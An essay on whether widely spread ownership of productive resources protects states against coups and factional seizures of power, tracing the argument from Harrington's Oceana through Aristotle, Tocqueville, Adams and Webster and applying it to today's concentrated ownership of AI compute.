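# Does Broad Ownership of Productive Resources Prevent Factions from Seizing Political Power?

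## The question and the terms it needs

The belief that a free state depends on widely spread property is one of the oldest in Western political thought. The English political writer James Harrington stated it most fully in *The Commonwealth of Oceana* (1656), arguing that power follows the ownership of land. He held that if ordinary citizens own most of a country's land, no group has both a reason to seize the state and the strength to do it. Later writers extended the idea to company shares and public investment funds, and a version of it is now applied to artificial intelligence. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) propose that democratic countries share data centres and the key parts of chip production among themselves, and that many parties keep access to the most advanced AI, so that nobody gathers extreme and hard-to-reverse power.

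The new proposal clearly resembles the old reasoning. Whether that reasoning supports the proposal depends on how ownership affects someone trying to seize power. Several of the terms involved also have everyday meanings that confuse the question.

A productive resource is anything that yields goods or income when used, such as a field, a factory, or a data center. Ownership of a resource is broad when most citizens hold a share and no small group holds most of it. If every adult in a country owns one share in the national power company but ten families own four-fifths of the stock, ownership of the company is not broad.

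In this literature, "republican" refers to a tradition that runs from Roman writers through Machiavelli and seventeenth-century England to the American founders, not to the American party. Writers in this tradition worried mainly about arbitrary power, meaning power that someone can use on you at will and without answering to you. The standard example is a slave whose kind master may not interfere for years but could start tomorrow. On the republican view, that is enough to make the slave unfree. Quentin Skinner, a historian, and Philip Pettit, a philosopher, brought this idea of liberty back into academic debate in the 1990s. It explains why republicans cared so much about property. A tenant whose landlord can evict him will tend to vote as the landlord likes, even if the landlord never mentions it.

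### Factions and seizures of power

A faction is a group of any size that acts together to gain political power for its own interest against that of the rest. This definition includes majorities as well as minorities, as James Madison's did in the tenth *Federalist* paper (1787). A seizure of power means taking or keeping control of the state outside its accepted rules. Most factional politics is legal. A party that wins an election, rewards its supporters and leaves when it loses may well be a faction, but it has not seized power. Seizures of power come in three main forms.

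The military coup is the most familiar way for a faction to seize power. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to unseat the chief executive, and they count it as successful if the plotters hold power for seven days. Because the plotters must be insiders, the definition excludes revolutions and civil wars, in which large numbers of ordinary people take part. In November 2025, army officers in Guinea-Bissau deposed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló a day before the results of a presidential election were expected, as Dawn's *Army seizes power in Guinea-Bissau* (2025) reported. Even this case is not clear-cut, because the general whom the officers installed for a year had been close to Embaló, according to Vanguard's *G/Bissau military appoints general as strongman following coup*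 (2025).

In a self-coup, someone who already holds the highest office breaks the rules in one quick move. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The decree lasted six hours. The court found that he meant to paralyse the legislature, according to KBS World's *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*. Yoon denies that declaring martial law was an insurrection and says he wanted to warn the opposition. The Seoul High Court will rule on his appeal on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

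Gradual dismantling is harder to date. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls it executive aggrandizement: an elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, each by a vote or a lawful decree. Hungary under Viktor Orbán is the usual example. *What's next for Péter Magyar*, in The Indian Express, recounts that after Orbán returned to office in 2010, his government brought in a new constitution after nine days of debate and lowered the retirement age for judges, which made room for loyalists on the courts. His party won four elections in a row. In April 2026 it lost to a rival party that took 138 of 199 seats, enough to rewrite the constitution again (Than and Komuves, *Hungary's conservative icon Orban defeated by centre-right opposition*). Hungary is therefore a borderline case under the definition, because Orbán changed the rules in his favor over sixteen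 years but kept the elections that eventually removed him.

The borders between these forms are rough. Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022 and another 90 incidents that nearly met the criteria, and it treats the self-coup as overlapping with the gradual kind. The borders still matter because Powell and Thyne leave self-coups out of their count, so a study that uses their data to test whether equal societies suffer fewer coups does not cover presidents who overthrow their own constitutions. Bermeo found in 2016 that both classic coups and self-coups against democracies had become much rarer since the Cold War, while executive aggrandizement had become more common. Soldiers still attempt coups, as in Guinea-Bissau and in Niger in August 2026, an attempt that Powell and Thyne have provisionally added to their data.

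Property plays a different part in each. A coup needs armed men who will follow orders for a few days, and who owns the farmland may hardly matter. Dismantling takes years of votes, money and friendly news coverage, and the effect of ownership is easy to see. Bermeo notes that Turkish media outlets often belong to holding companies that depend on government contracts, which leaves journalists to choose between speaking freely and keeping their jobs. Harrington expected power to follow property, but in Hungary a good deal of property went to allies of those already in power. Companies under thirteen of Orbán's closest allies won €28 billion in government contracts between 2010 and 2025, according to a *Financial Times* count cited by The Indian Express.

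### Motive, means and resistance

The claim that broad ownership protects against all this bundles together three separate claims.

There are three claims about how broad ownership prevents factions from seizing power. The first is that it weakens the motive. Citizens who own enough to live on have something to lose in an upheaval, and without vast estates there is no oligarchy that needs the state to guard its property and less for a usurper to confiscate. The second is that it removes the means, because without concentrated wealth nobody can pay an army or keep thousands of dependants who must obey. The third is that it enables everyone else to resist, because people who cannot be starved out or evicted can refuse orders, organise and fight back.

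Each of these can hold without the others. In a country of comfortable smallholders with a professional army, the officers may have no economic grievance but still hold every heavy weapon, so they have less motive to seize power but keep the means. The reverse happened in Senegal in 1962. Prime Minister Mamadou Dia had the motive, but his coup attempt failed, as Powell and Thyne recount, because he could not win support throughout the military. He lacked the means because of the soldiers' choice, not the distribution of land. In South Korea, resistance worked alone. Yoon had a quarrel with the legislature and formal command of the troops, but he failed because, in the words of Asia Times, which classes the episode as an attempted self-coup, "Party leaders united to vote against Yoon." The distribution of ownership had no visible effect on the outcome.

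The three claims also differ in what must be true for them to hold. A claim about motive has to cover every group able to act, since one willing group is enough, and people seize power for reasons that have little to do with wealth, such as fear of prosecution, faith or ambition. A claim about means assumes less about psychology but depends heavily on how many people a seizure requires. The winning coalition is the smallest group that could take and hold the state if its members acted together. If that coalition has to include a hundred thousand people, broad ownership makes it hard to assemble, because few of them are desperate or dependent. If fifty officers are enough, the holdings of millions of farmers may not affect the attempt at all, and defeating it depends on resistance afterward. Resistance requires coordination as well as assets, because a million owners who cannot communicate,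 or who each wait for someone else to act first, may lose to a few thousand people with a plan.

Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not evidence for all of them. If more equal countries have fewer coups, we cannot tell from the correlation alone whether this is because their citizens were contented, their plotters lacked money, or their streets were hard to control.

### Owning, controlling and having access

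A farmer who works his own field takes the income, makes the decisions and uses the land. With larger assets, these roles are split among different people. A nurse whose pension fund holds shares in a power company has income rights (a claim to some of the earnings) but in practice no say over which plants the company builds. The company's managers have control rights (the power to decide how the asset is used), though they may own very little of it. A household on the grid has access, which means it gets electricity as long as it pays and the company keeps supplying it.

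Access is the weakest of these positions because somebody else can end it. Cheap access may still do more for most people's lives than a small shareholding would, but a republican asks who could cut off whom, and a customer is easier to cut off than an owner with a vote. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) applies a similar test to AI companies in the language of European human rights law. Marciniak argues that the danger is greatest when people need a service, cannot easily replace the provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and cannot get those decisions reviewed. Market power then becomes what Marciniak calls "private governance", which can happen even while the technology's benefits spread widely. The article is a narrative review and does not try to measure how often this happens, but its distinction between sharing benefits and sharing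 decisions is the one that matters here.

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres across democratic countries, which changes where the machines are located, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties, which affects who can use it. Neither measure would make ordinary citizens owners or settle who decides what the machines do.

### Compute and who holds it

Compute, short for computing power, is the chips, data centres and electricity that run AI. Its two main uses are training and inference. Training builds a model by using chips to process vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. The model's owner can run many copies at once. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026),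 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training. Frontier compute is compute that can build or run the most advanced AI systems.

Writers who worry about concentrated power tend to focus on compute because it is the most physical ingredient of AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, whereas the holder of a chip can keep others from using it. Compute resembles land in that respect, but the resemblance is doubtful in others, such as its cost and how poorly it divides into household-sized shares.

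Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to the latest ownership estimate from Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts compute by country rather than by owner. It estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

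Those figures cover all AI chips. The leading developers use only some of these chips, and most of those developers are not at the top of the ownership table. Epoch AI measures their computing power in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. Its middle estimates for December 2025 are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's frontier laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The total is about 6 million, or roughly 30 per cent of the world total implied by Google's holdings. Owners could presumably redirect much of the remainder to frontier work, so *potential* frontier compute is larger than the amount in use.

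OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the compute they use from cloud companies, so owner and renter each have some control over the same machines, on terms set by contract. The billion or so people who use OpenAI's products have only access. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors or data-centre developers may own part of a site that the public associates with one technology company, and that the company may have pledged the site as security for debt. A machine's location doesn't reliably show who uses it either, since, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) observes, customers can use many of these machines remotely. On any of these measures, ownership of compute is now about as narrow as ownership of a major resource gets, unless one counts the millions of people who hold technology shares through pensions and index funds, and whether they should count depends on what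 control those holdings give them.

### The answers on offer

Harrington argued that broad ownership prevents factions from seizing power, as long as the law stops property from becoming concentrated again. He called the division of land among one ruler, the few and the many the "balance of property", and held that it determines the form of government. To maintain the balance, he proposed an agrarian law, which limits how much land one person may hold or inherit. He also proposed rotation, which requires office-holders to leave after a fixed term and wait before serving again. In the twentieth century, the economist James Meade and the philosopher John Rawls defended a related scheme called property-owning democracy, in which institutions keep productive capital in many hands.

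Madison thought faction had too many causes for any distribution of property to remove it, and relied instead on a large republic and divided institutions. Other critics accept that property matters but fear that a majority of citizens with equal holdings might still combine to rob the minority. A more sceptical school holds that armies decide whether a faction can seize power. A modern objection, aimed more at company shares than at land, is that scattered owners collect dividends while managers run the firm.

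These positions differ on five points. The first is motive, or whether people with equal holdings still have reason to seize the state. The second is coalition, or how few people can seize it. The third is scale, meaning the size of both the country and the resource. An argument built on family farms may fail for a capital-intensive resource, one that yields little until somebody has spent large sums on equipment. The fourth is control, or whether owners direct what they own. The fifth is force. Harrington could assume that a usurper needed thousands of men to carry weapons and that landholders would feed them. Machines that do soldiers' work would weaken that assumption, regardless of who owned the land.

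## Harrington's argument that power follows property

Harrington wrote for a country that had fought two civil wars, beheaded its king in 1649 and come under army rule. According to Ducrocq, in *The Debate on Property during the First English Revolution 1647-1659*, he had attended Charles I as a gentleman of the bedchamber during the king's captivity, so he saw the monarchy fall at close range. His book describes an imaginary commonwealth, Oceana, which is plainly England, with Scotland as Marpesia and Ireland as Panopea. Its founder, the Lord Archon, is an idealised Oliver Cromwell who gives the country a constitution and then resigns, although the citizens soon call him back. Harrington wanted to explain why the old monarchy had collapsed and to design a government that would last.

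### Bread, armies and land

In *The Commonwealth of Oceana*, Harrington argues that wealth gives power because people have to eat. He distinguishes this power from the authority a wise man may have because others choose to listen to him. Anyone who lacks bread becomes the servant of whoever will feed him, and a man who feeds a whole people rules them. Most food and income in seventeenth-century England came from land, so people depended on landowners for food.

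Harrington argues that even if soldiers decide who rules, whoever owns the land controls the soldiers because he can feed them. He accepts Thomas Hobbes's claim, made five years earlier in *Leviathan*, that agreements are only words unless a sword enforces them. But a sword is useless without an army to wield it, and "an army is a beast that has a great belly, and must be fed". The Ottoman sultan could ignore his subjects' consent because he owned the land and granted it to his cavalrymen, the Timariots, for life in return for service. An English king had to bargain with his nobles because their tenants and retainers made up his army.

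A ruler might still tax other people's land and pay his soldiers in cash. Harrington thinks this can work only for a while, though he never says how long. He compares it to living by robbing orchards, since the trees grow on other men's land and the owners come to hate the thief. Much of his argument depends on this claim, but he supports it with little more than a maxim that no prince is safe once his people hate him. Yet his first readers were living under a tax-funded army that had already dominated politics for years.

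If the step holds, the form of government follows from how the land is divided. When one man owns all of it, or about three-quarters, the result is absolute monarchy, as in Turkey. When a nobility owns that much, with or without the clergy, the result is a mixed monarchy of king and lords, as in Spain, Poland and, until shortly before Harrington wrote, England. When neither one man nor a few own enough to outweigh everyone else, the result is a commonwealth, though Harrington gives no figure for this case.

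Harrington allows that force can sustain a government that doesn't match the distribution of land. He calls this tyranny if a prince benefits, oligarchy if a few do and anarchy if the people do. He expects it to be brief, because the landowners still have the means to bring it down. His theory is therefore about which governments last. An armed group might well seize a state whose land other people own, but on Harrington's view it could not keep the state for long unless it took the land too.

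An even split is worse than any of the three stable cases. If nobles hold about half the land and the people the other half, neither side can rule securely and neither has to give way, so one must "eat out the other". Harrington says the people did this to the nobles in Athens, and the nobles did it to the people in Rome. When a prince and the people hold half each, as under the Roman emperors, he expects slaughter on both sides. Harrington doesn't say so, but this implies that a country moving from narrow to broad ownership is in most danger about halfway.

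Harrington's main evidence is English history. By his count, at most 250 medieval lords held about 60,000 knights' fees, units of land that each owed the king an armed man. Then Henry VII, wary of the nobles who had put him on the throne, passed laws that protected farms of twenty acres or more, broke up the lords' armed retinues and made it easier to sell estates. Farmers who could live off their own land no longer had to march for a lord. Henry VIII dissolved the monasteries, and much of their land also went to commoners. By the time Charles I quarrelled with Parliament, the nobility was too weak to protect him. Harrington concludes that the old government had already dissolved and that this caused the Civil War.

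Harrington's account is plausible, but he could not measure how land was divided. His sources put the yearly value of a knight's fee anywhere from £10 to £40, and he regrets that this keeps him from demonstrating the balance of property exactly. He instead infers the lords' share of the land from the size of the army they supplied, which assumes the link between land and soldiers that his history is supposed to prove.

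### Interest and power

Harrington judges every constitution by whether any person or group under it has both the motive and the means for sedition. He calls a government perfect when no one has an interest in disturbing it or, "having the interest, can have the power".

Both kinds of monarchy fail the test. The sultan depends on the Janissaries, his standing infantry, who often have reason to revolt and always have the strength to kill him. A king who depends on nobles faces the same danger, and revolts against him last longer because a lord with tenants can sustain a war for years. Harrington's example is the Wars of the Roses, in which ordinary people depended on the lords who started the quarrel and so fought in it, though it did not concern them.

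The test requires a constitution to remove either the interest or the power. Harrington claims that his own design removes both, so that parties inside it "neither would resist if they could, nor could if they would". Removing both would be much safer, since one protection would remain if the other failed. However, several of his arguments establish only one of these protections.

Harrington holds that inequality of property and office divides a commonwealth into parties, because those on top try to keep their advantage and those below try to catch up. His standard example is the long struggle between the Roman nobility and the common people. Where possessions and access to office are equal, he thinks, people have nothing to struggle over, just as a pair of scales with equal weights does not tip.

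Harrington's England had many parties that did not divide neatly by wealth. Royalists faced republicans, supporters of a national church faced those who wanted liberty of conscience, and some Protestants held that only the "saints" should govern. Harrington attributes these divisions to confusion, because people had not understood that the balance had shifted to them and had no settled government to hold them together. His remedy is to admit the royalists on equal terms, since men with the same possessions and the same security have the same reason to defend them. If the royalists are excluded, he argues, they will fight. He thus predicts that quarrels of opinion will fade once property and office are equal, but he shows this happening only in his own story, where the royalists are happier with the new government than anyone else soon after the founding of Oceana. Even there, the Archon gets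 12,000 soldiers, funded by a monthly tax, for up to three years to deal with dissenting parties.

### The agrarian law and the 5,000 proprietors

Other Englishmen had argued about land and power before Harrington. Ducrocq describes the army debates at Putney in 1647, where the Levellers asked for votes for small owners and wage earners, and the army's leaders feared that voters without property would vote property away. Two years later the Diggers began farming common land together and rejected private ownership of land. Harrington kept private property but limited how much a person could own. Ducrocq stresses that he aimed to prevent gross disparities, and she quotes his stated purpose of ensuring that power "can never swerve out of the hands of the many".

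The law works mainly through inheritance. As Harrington sets it out, a man with more than one son and land worth over £2,000 a year must divide the land among his sons. If equal shares would come to more than £2,000 each, he divides it equally. If they would come to less, he may favour the eldest, but only up to £2,000. An estate of £20,000 with five sons therefore becomes five estates of £4,000, each of which faces the same rule in the next generation. An estate of £3,000 with two sons can go £2,000 to the elder and £1,000 to the younger. Nobody may buy land that takes him above £2,000 a year. Dowries stop at £1,500, so that fortunes don't recombine through marriage, although an heiress keeps what she lawfully inherits. The ceiling is £500 in Scotland and £2,000 in Ireland, and anyone convicted of holding more forfeits the excess to the state. (The modern edition that Ducrocq quotes requires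 division only above £5,000 a year but keeps £2,000 as the limit for the eldest son's share.)

The famous figure of 5,000 comes from dividing the total by the ceiling. Harrington's numbers imply that all the land in Oceana yields £10 million a year:

£10,000,000 ÷ £2,000 = 5,000 proprietors

Harrington argues that however much land changes hands, it can never belong to fewer than 5,000 people. This isn't quite right under his own rules. An only son inherits everything, so an estate worth £10,000 a year that passes through a line of only sons leaves one person holding the land Harrington allots to five, for as long as the line lasts. Harrington thinks at most 300 people hold land worth more than £2,000 a year when the law begins, and he expects their families to divide it.

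He then supposes the worst case, in which ownership has shrunk to 5,000 people, and gives three reasons why the government would still be safe. The 5,000 would not repeal the agrarian law, because that would mean agreeing to rob one another. They would not bring in a king, because they would have to pay for him and get nothing in return. And they would not shut the rest of the people out of government, because they would gain nothing by it and would ruin their own militia.

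In his first reason, Harrington treats the 5,000 as a single body. But a majority of them could agree to rob the others, a weakness that the royalist writer Matthew Wren soon attacked. The second reason is about motive, and Harrington later supports it with a calculation. Restoring the old monarchy would mean handing the land back to about 300 lords. Oceana's two assemblies have about 1,300 members, so even if all were royalists, 1,000 would stand to lose and would vote no. This assumes that a king cannot return without the old distribution of land, which the Restoration of 1660 soon tested. The third reason is partly about means, because the people the owners would exclude are also their soldiers.

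Harrington calls it almost impossible that ownership would shrink to 5,000 people. But his muster figures imply about a million male citizens, so 5,000 owners would be one in two hundred of them. By his first premise, the landless would depend on those owners for bread. The agrarian law limits how much land one person can own but guarantees no one a minimum, so a country could obey it fully without having broad ownership, meaning that most citizens hold a share.

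Harrington has a better argument against a general who tries to make himself king. He thinks the general must settle his army on land, which means confiscating it. This works when a few people own everything, as it did when William the Conqueror took the English earldoms for his followers. Where many people have equal shares, each seizure brings in little and makes another enemy, so confiscation is "not only dangerous but fruitless". The general would also have no good way to use the land. If he copied the sultan and granted it for service, England could support only a small force, since even Greece, which was larger and more fertile, supported only 16,000 Timariots. If he granted it to his soldiers for life, men who expected to inherit estates of their own would refuse the terms. If he let them pass it on to their children, they would become ordinary landowners with the same interests as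 everyone else. The only alternative is an army that lives on taxes, and to rule that out Harrington must again rely on the weak step about the orchard.

Harrington also saw that the state itself could upset the balance of property. By the twenty-first year of his imaginary commonwealth, public lands bring in £1 million a year, and the citizens worry that the treasury will buy up the private holdings on which their freedom depends. They pass a law forbidding the state to buy more land.

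### Rotation, the ballot and arms

Oceana has two fundamental laws, the agrarian and the ballot, and Harrington uses "ballot" to cover rotation as well. The agrarian law keeps property equal, and the ballot extends that equality to political office. Each of the fifty districts, or tribes, elects two senators and seven deputies a year for three-year terms. A third of each assembly leaves every year, and members must stay out for three years before they can serve again. Harrington warns that without rotation a commonwealth shrinks to a party, because the people in office become a group with its own interests even if they own no more land than their neighbours.

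Each voter votes in secret by dropping a linen pellet, which makes no sound, into a box with two hidden compartments. A councillor named Epimonus mocks this. He has watched the Venetians vote in silence and thinks a council where nobody speaks is a contradiction, whereas in the English Parliament a man could talk, learn and make himself known. The Archon answers that some men give way to an enemy's frown and others to a friend's, so an open vote is rarely an honest one. With the box, a candidate "neither knows whom to thank, nor whom to challenge". Secrecy stops a landlord from controlling the votes of the people he feeds, even though it gives them no land.

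Having two assemblies also keeps the members of a single council from fighting over the benefits among themselves, which is what Harrington means by being factious. He compares the arrangement to two girls sharing a cake. If one cuts and the other chooses, the one who cuts has a reason to cut fairly. In Oceana the Senate debates and proposes, and the people's assembly accepts or rejects. To keep these roles separate, Harrington has anyone who tries to start a debate in a popular assembly arrested and sent to the Council of War.

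His survey of earlier republics shows why he thought that land needed this help.

| Republic | Land | Office | What happened, in Harrington's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Equal lots | The council chose its own successors; judges served for irregular terms | The people asked for a king |
| Sparta | Equal lots | Hereditary kings; senators for life | Stable until it gave up its division of land |
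| Athens | Weak agrarian law | The whole Senate changed every year, by lot | Inexperienced senators could not restrain the people |
| Rome | Agrarian laws that nobody observed | Nobles monopolised the high offices | The nobles' ambition destroyed it |
| Venice | No clear agrarian law | Rotation, but among a few families | No strife between Senate and people |

Venice fits the theory badly because it has the best record of internal peace in the table but no proper agrarian law. Harrington calls it the most equal republic so far, but only within its small class of citizens, and he gives most of the credit to its voting system.

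Rome poses a more important difficulty for Harrington. He says that if the Roman people had gained entry to the Senate and the magistracies in time, they would have passed their agrarian law and kept it. So who held office determined how land was distributed. Harrington's general rule is that government grows out of property, but the Roman case shows influence running in both directions, because a broad distribution of property survives only while its owners have enough political power to defend it.

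Landowning citizens also need weapons. At the first muster, an orator asks the citizens what two or three thousand of them could do, unarmed, against a single troop of mercenaries who came to tell them how to vote. Harrington therefore makes every citizen a soldier. Men from eighteen to thirty form the marching army, and older men garrison the country. Land can feed an army but does not arm or train its owner, so Harrington's defence against a coup needs the militia as well as the agrarian law.

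### Philautus and the Archon

Harrington has Philautus, a young nobleman on the council that drafts the constitution, argue against the agrarian law. Philautus is heir to £10,000 a year and has four younger brothers, so the law would leave him with £2,000. He raises six objections, and the Archon answers each.

Philautus begins by calling the law unnecessary, since Venice and the other republics of his day manage without one. Harrington's Archon replies that the Swiss and the Dutch effectively have an agrarian law, because their inheritance rules divide land among a man's children and so prevent a great nobility from forming. In Venice the citizens are all nobles, and officials limit how much they can spend on display. This answer weakens the case for the exact law in *Oceana*, since ordinary inheritance rules seem to be enough, but it supports the more general claim that something has to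 keep estates from accumulating.

The next charge is that agrarian laws are dangerous. Machiavelli had written that the struggle over one destroyed Rome. The Archon thinks Machiavelli has this backwards, because once a rich Roman like Crassus could say that a senator was not wealthy unless he could pay an army, the republic was finished whether or not anyone proposed a land law. Elsewhere in the book, Harrington says that the nobles quietly took conquered land that should have gone to the people, grew rich on it and bought out the small farmers. By the time the Gracchi, two brothers, tried to recover the land by force, the people were already too weak. Later the general Sulla settled forty-seven legions on land he had confiscated from citizens, and the emperors built on that foundation. Hammersley, in *The Inspiration Behind Oceana*, finds the same reading of Rome in Petrus Cunaeus, a writer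 on the Hebrew state. Cunaeus also gave Harrington a religious defence by arguing that Moses had followed God's instructions in setting up the jubilee, the biblical law that returned land to its original families.

Harrington concedes part of the objection in his account of Rome, where he says that the Gracchi did harm. An agrarian law imposed after property has become concentrated can set off the conflict it is supposed to prevent, so his reply works only for a country where land ownership is already widespread, as he believed it was in England.

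Philautus then argues that such a law cannot keep out monarchy, since Israel divided its land equally on God's orders and still asked for a king. The Archon answers that nobody seized power in Israel. The people freely chose a king, a folly God permitted, and the division of land was so sound that their commonwealth kept re-forming for centuries afterwards. Elsewhere Harrington gives a more ordinary reason: Israel's borders were open, enemies kept invading, and desperate people will try anything. This second explanation is more worrying, because any country can face an invasion. Harrington concludes that a people with equal holdings can lose its freedom only by consent. Frightened voters could therefore still give a ruler whatever power he asks for, and modern self-coups and the gradual dismantling of democracy often start with leaders whom voters chose.

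Philautus also complains that the law ruins great families. The Archon replies that it takes nothing from anyone now living, and that in a family with five sons, four gain and one loses. He says the English treat their children like a litter of puppies, keeping one in the lap and drowning five. Philautus also expects the law to destroy industry, because the Spartans, who had equal lots, had no trades and nothing to do except fight. The Archon points out that Oceana's law limits land but not money, so a merchant can grow as rich as he likes, and that a man can own further estates in Scotland and Ireland.

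This defence of industry leaves a gap in the theory. In the same speech, the Archon blames Sparta's fall on the gold that its general Lysander brought home from Athens, and Rome's on riches and luxury. If money can ruin a republic, a law that doesn't cover money protects it only partly. Harrington answers that wealth without land has no roots and seldom supports lasting power, except in trading cities.

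Finally, Philautus says that an agrarian law can't be introduced in England because estates there are scattered among one another under many kinds of tenure, and no country in that condition has ever introduced one. The Archon replies that the Exchequer still has an old survey of the whole nation, so officials could make a new one and use it to apply the £2,000 limit. He admits that the different kinds of rent will cause trouble and leaves the details to Parliament. Philautus has the stronger case, at least on precedent, because the Archon's examples of Israel and Sparta both involved dividing the land afresh.

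### Who counted as the people

Harrington's "people" is much smaller than the population. His first rule separates citizens from servants, who are excluded "while such" and become citizens if they can support themselves. Harrington treats this as too obvious to need proof, and it does follow from his premise, because if a servant belongs to whoever feeds him, his vote would be one more vote for his master. The Levellers at Putney excluded servants on similar grounds. But the exclusion means that Oceana deals with the most dependent men by keeping them out of politics, and the agrarian law promises them no land.

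Women cannot vote, nor can men who have squandered their inheritance. Harrington says that the extremely poor cannot be trusted with a commonwealth, because poor soldiers might betray the army for bread. Citizens worth more than £100 a year serve as cavalry and the rest as infantry. Every senator must come from the cavalry class, as must three of the seven deputies whom each tribe elects. Only men aged thirty or over vote in the parishes, where elections begin, and unmarried men cannot sit in either national assembly. Protestants may form their own congregations, but the guarantee of free worship does not cover Catholics or Jews.

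Harrington does not apply this argument to the provinces of Scotland and Ireland. He thinks a state must not let a province's landowners govern it, since they would soon make it an independent country. At home, he recommends broad ownership to secure freedom, but he recommends breaking up the Scottish nobles' estates partly because the new owners would need Oceana's protection to keep their land.

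## Other versions of the case, from Aristotle to public stakes in AI

Harrington's argument depends on the premise that land feeds armies. Other defenders of broad ownership reach a similar conclusion without that premise, but they disagree about how broad ownership protects a state. Some think it makes citizens content or cautious, while others think it keeps rich families from building up private power. People who now want to spread the ownership or use of AI draw on both ideas, although several of them care mainly about dividing the gains fairly.

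### Citizens with something to lose

Nearly two thousand years before Harrington, Aristotle argued in *Politics* that states with a large middle class are the safest. His reasons mostly concern character and desire. The very rich grow up in such luxury that they never learn to obey, even at school, and the very poor are so used to submission that they cannot command. A city with only these two groups has masters who despise their slaves and slaves who envy their masters. Middle-class citizens can both rule and obey. They don't covet their neighbours' goods, and they own too little for the poor to covet theirs, so they "neither plot against others, nor are themselves plotted against".

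Besides that argument about motive, Aristotle makes one about numbers. He wants the middle class to outweigh the rich and poor together, or at least each alone, so that it can tip the balance against whichever side tries to dominate. In a city with 100 rich citizens, 400 poor and 500 in the middle, neither the rich nor the poor can get their way unless the middle class goes along. This doesn't require equal holdings, or even an end to great wealth. Aristotle also thinks that large states suffer less from faction than small ones, because a small state easily splits into rich and poor with nobody in between.

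His evidence is thin. He admits that this kind of constitution has "rarely, if ever, existed", because the middle class was usually small and the winners of each struggle treated power as a prize. He cites great lawgivers such as Solon as proof of the middle class's quality, but they are weak evidence that cities with many middling citizens had fewer plots. His more useful comparison is that democracies last longer than oligarchies. But he says that the middle class is larger in democracies and also has a greater share in government, and either could explain the difference.

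Tocqueville, a French political writer who toured the United States in the early 1830s, gives a fuller account of why small owners avoid upheaval. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he argues that equality makes revolutions rarer. Almost every revolution, he says, has tried either to create inequality or to destroy it, so revolutionaries find few recruits in a country where most people have something to lose and little to gain by taking from others.

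Tocqueville's small owners badly want to get rich, but they see no one to rob and are afraid of losing what they have. The poor have little to lose and the rich have grown used to their fortunes, whereas people with a modest amount of property think constantly about losing it. Money and goods make them more anxious than land does, because a landowner can hope to keep his fields through a revolution, while a merchant's stock may disappear in a day. Harrington distrusted movable wealth because it had no roots, but Tocqueville thought this was why its owners were so cautious.

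An ambitious leader in such a country may get applause, but his listeners soon go back to their own affairs. He fails "not because he is conquered, but because he is alone". Tocqueville later adds that tyranny has few opportunities where nobody has much power or wealth, and that the general moderation restrains even the ruler.

Caution of this kind protects a state only against someone who needs many followers. A general with a few loyal regiments doesn't, and owners who are too timid to join a revolt may not try to stop one either. Tocqueville wrote that people in equal conditions tend to live apart and neglect public affairs, and that a minority can sometimes carry out a revolution most people don't want. Eleven years later, when France had millions of small peasant owners, its elected president, Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, used the army to dissolve the National Assembly. Soldiers briefly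 jailed Tocqueville and other deputies who protested.

Tocqueville also predicted that any great revolution in the United States would come from the presence of black Americans, and that inequality would cause it. The Civil War began in 1861. The widespread ownership he admired was ownership by white citizens, whose property included enslaved people.

### Laws that break up estates

The American revolutionaries took their version of the argument directly from Harrington. In May 1776, John Adams wrote to James Sullivan, a Massachusetts politician, that Harrington had shown that power always follows property. Adams thought this as certain in politics as the equality of action and reaction in mechanics. He concluded that the only way to keep power on the side of liberty was to make it easy for everyone to acquire land in small parcels, so that the multitude would own most of it and have the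 means to protect its own liberty. He relied on adding new small landowners rather than limiting the size of estates. This was easier in America than in England because American governments could hand out land that they had bought or taken from Native Americans.

Adams was mainly writing to oppose a change in the right to vote. Sullivan had complained that Massachusetts men without an estate worth 40 shillings a year had to obey laws they could not consent to. Adams answered that men without property depend on whoever feeds, clothes and employs them, and vote as a rich man directs. The same premise led him to support both giving land to the poor and keeping them from voting until they had it. Harrington had excluded servants on similar grounds.

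Sullivan also wanted to give wealthier men more weight in votes on money. Adams called this impossible because property in any community "is Shifting every Hour" and nobody could keep a record of it. Eleven years later, another writer's case centred on this constant shifting.

Noah Webster, who later compiled the dictionary, wrote *An Examination into the Leading Principles of the Federal Constitution* (1787) to defend the proposed Constitution. In it, he blames the power of the English nobility on primogeniture, which gives the whole estate to the eldest son, and entail, which fixes the line of heirs in advance so that no owner can sell or divide the land. He wants every state to ban entails permanently and let estates pass from hand to hand. He thinks equal property, together with "a necessity of alienation", meaning the transfer of property to other people, will keep breaking up alliances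 of powerful families.

Webster's argument chiefly concerns the means of seizing power. A family that holds the same great estate for two centuries gains tenants, allies and habitual deference, which it would not gain if it had to divide or sell the land. He calls entails more dangerous to liberty than a standing army, and he ranks widely held land above a free press and trial by jury. He reasons that if the people have property, they will have the power to defend all their other rights. He adds that education will help them notice encroachments and resist at once, so his argument also covers resistance.

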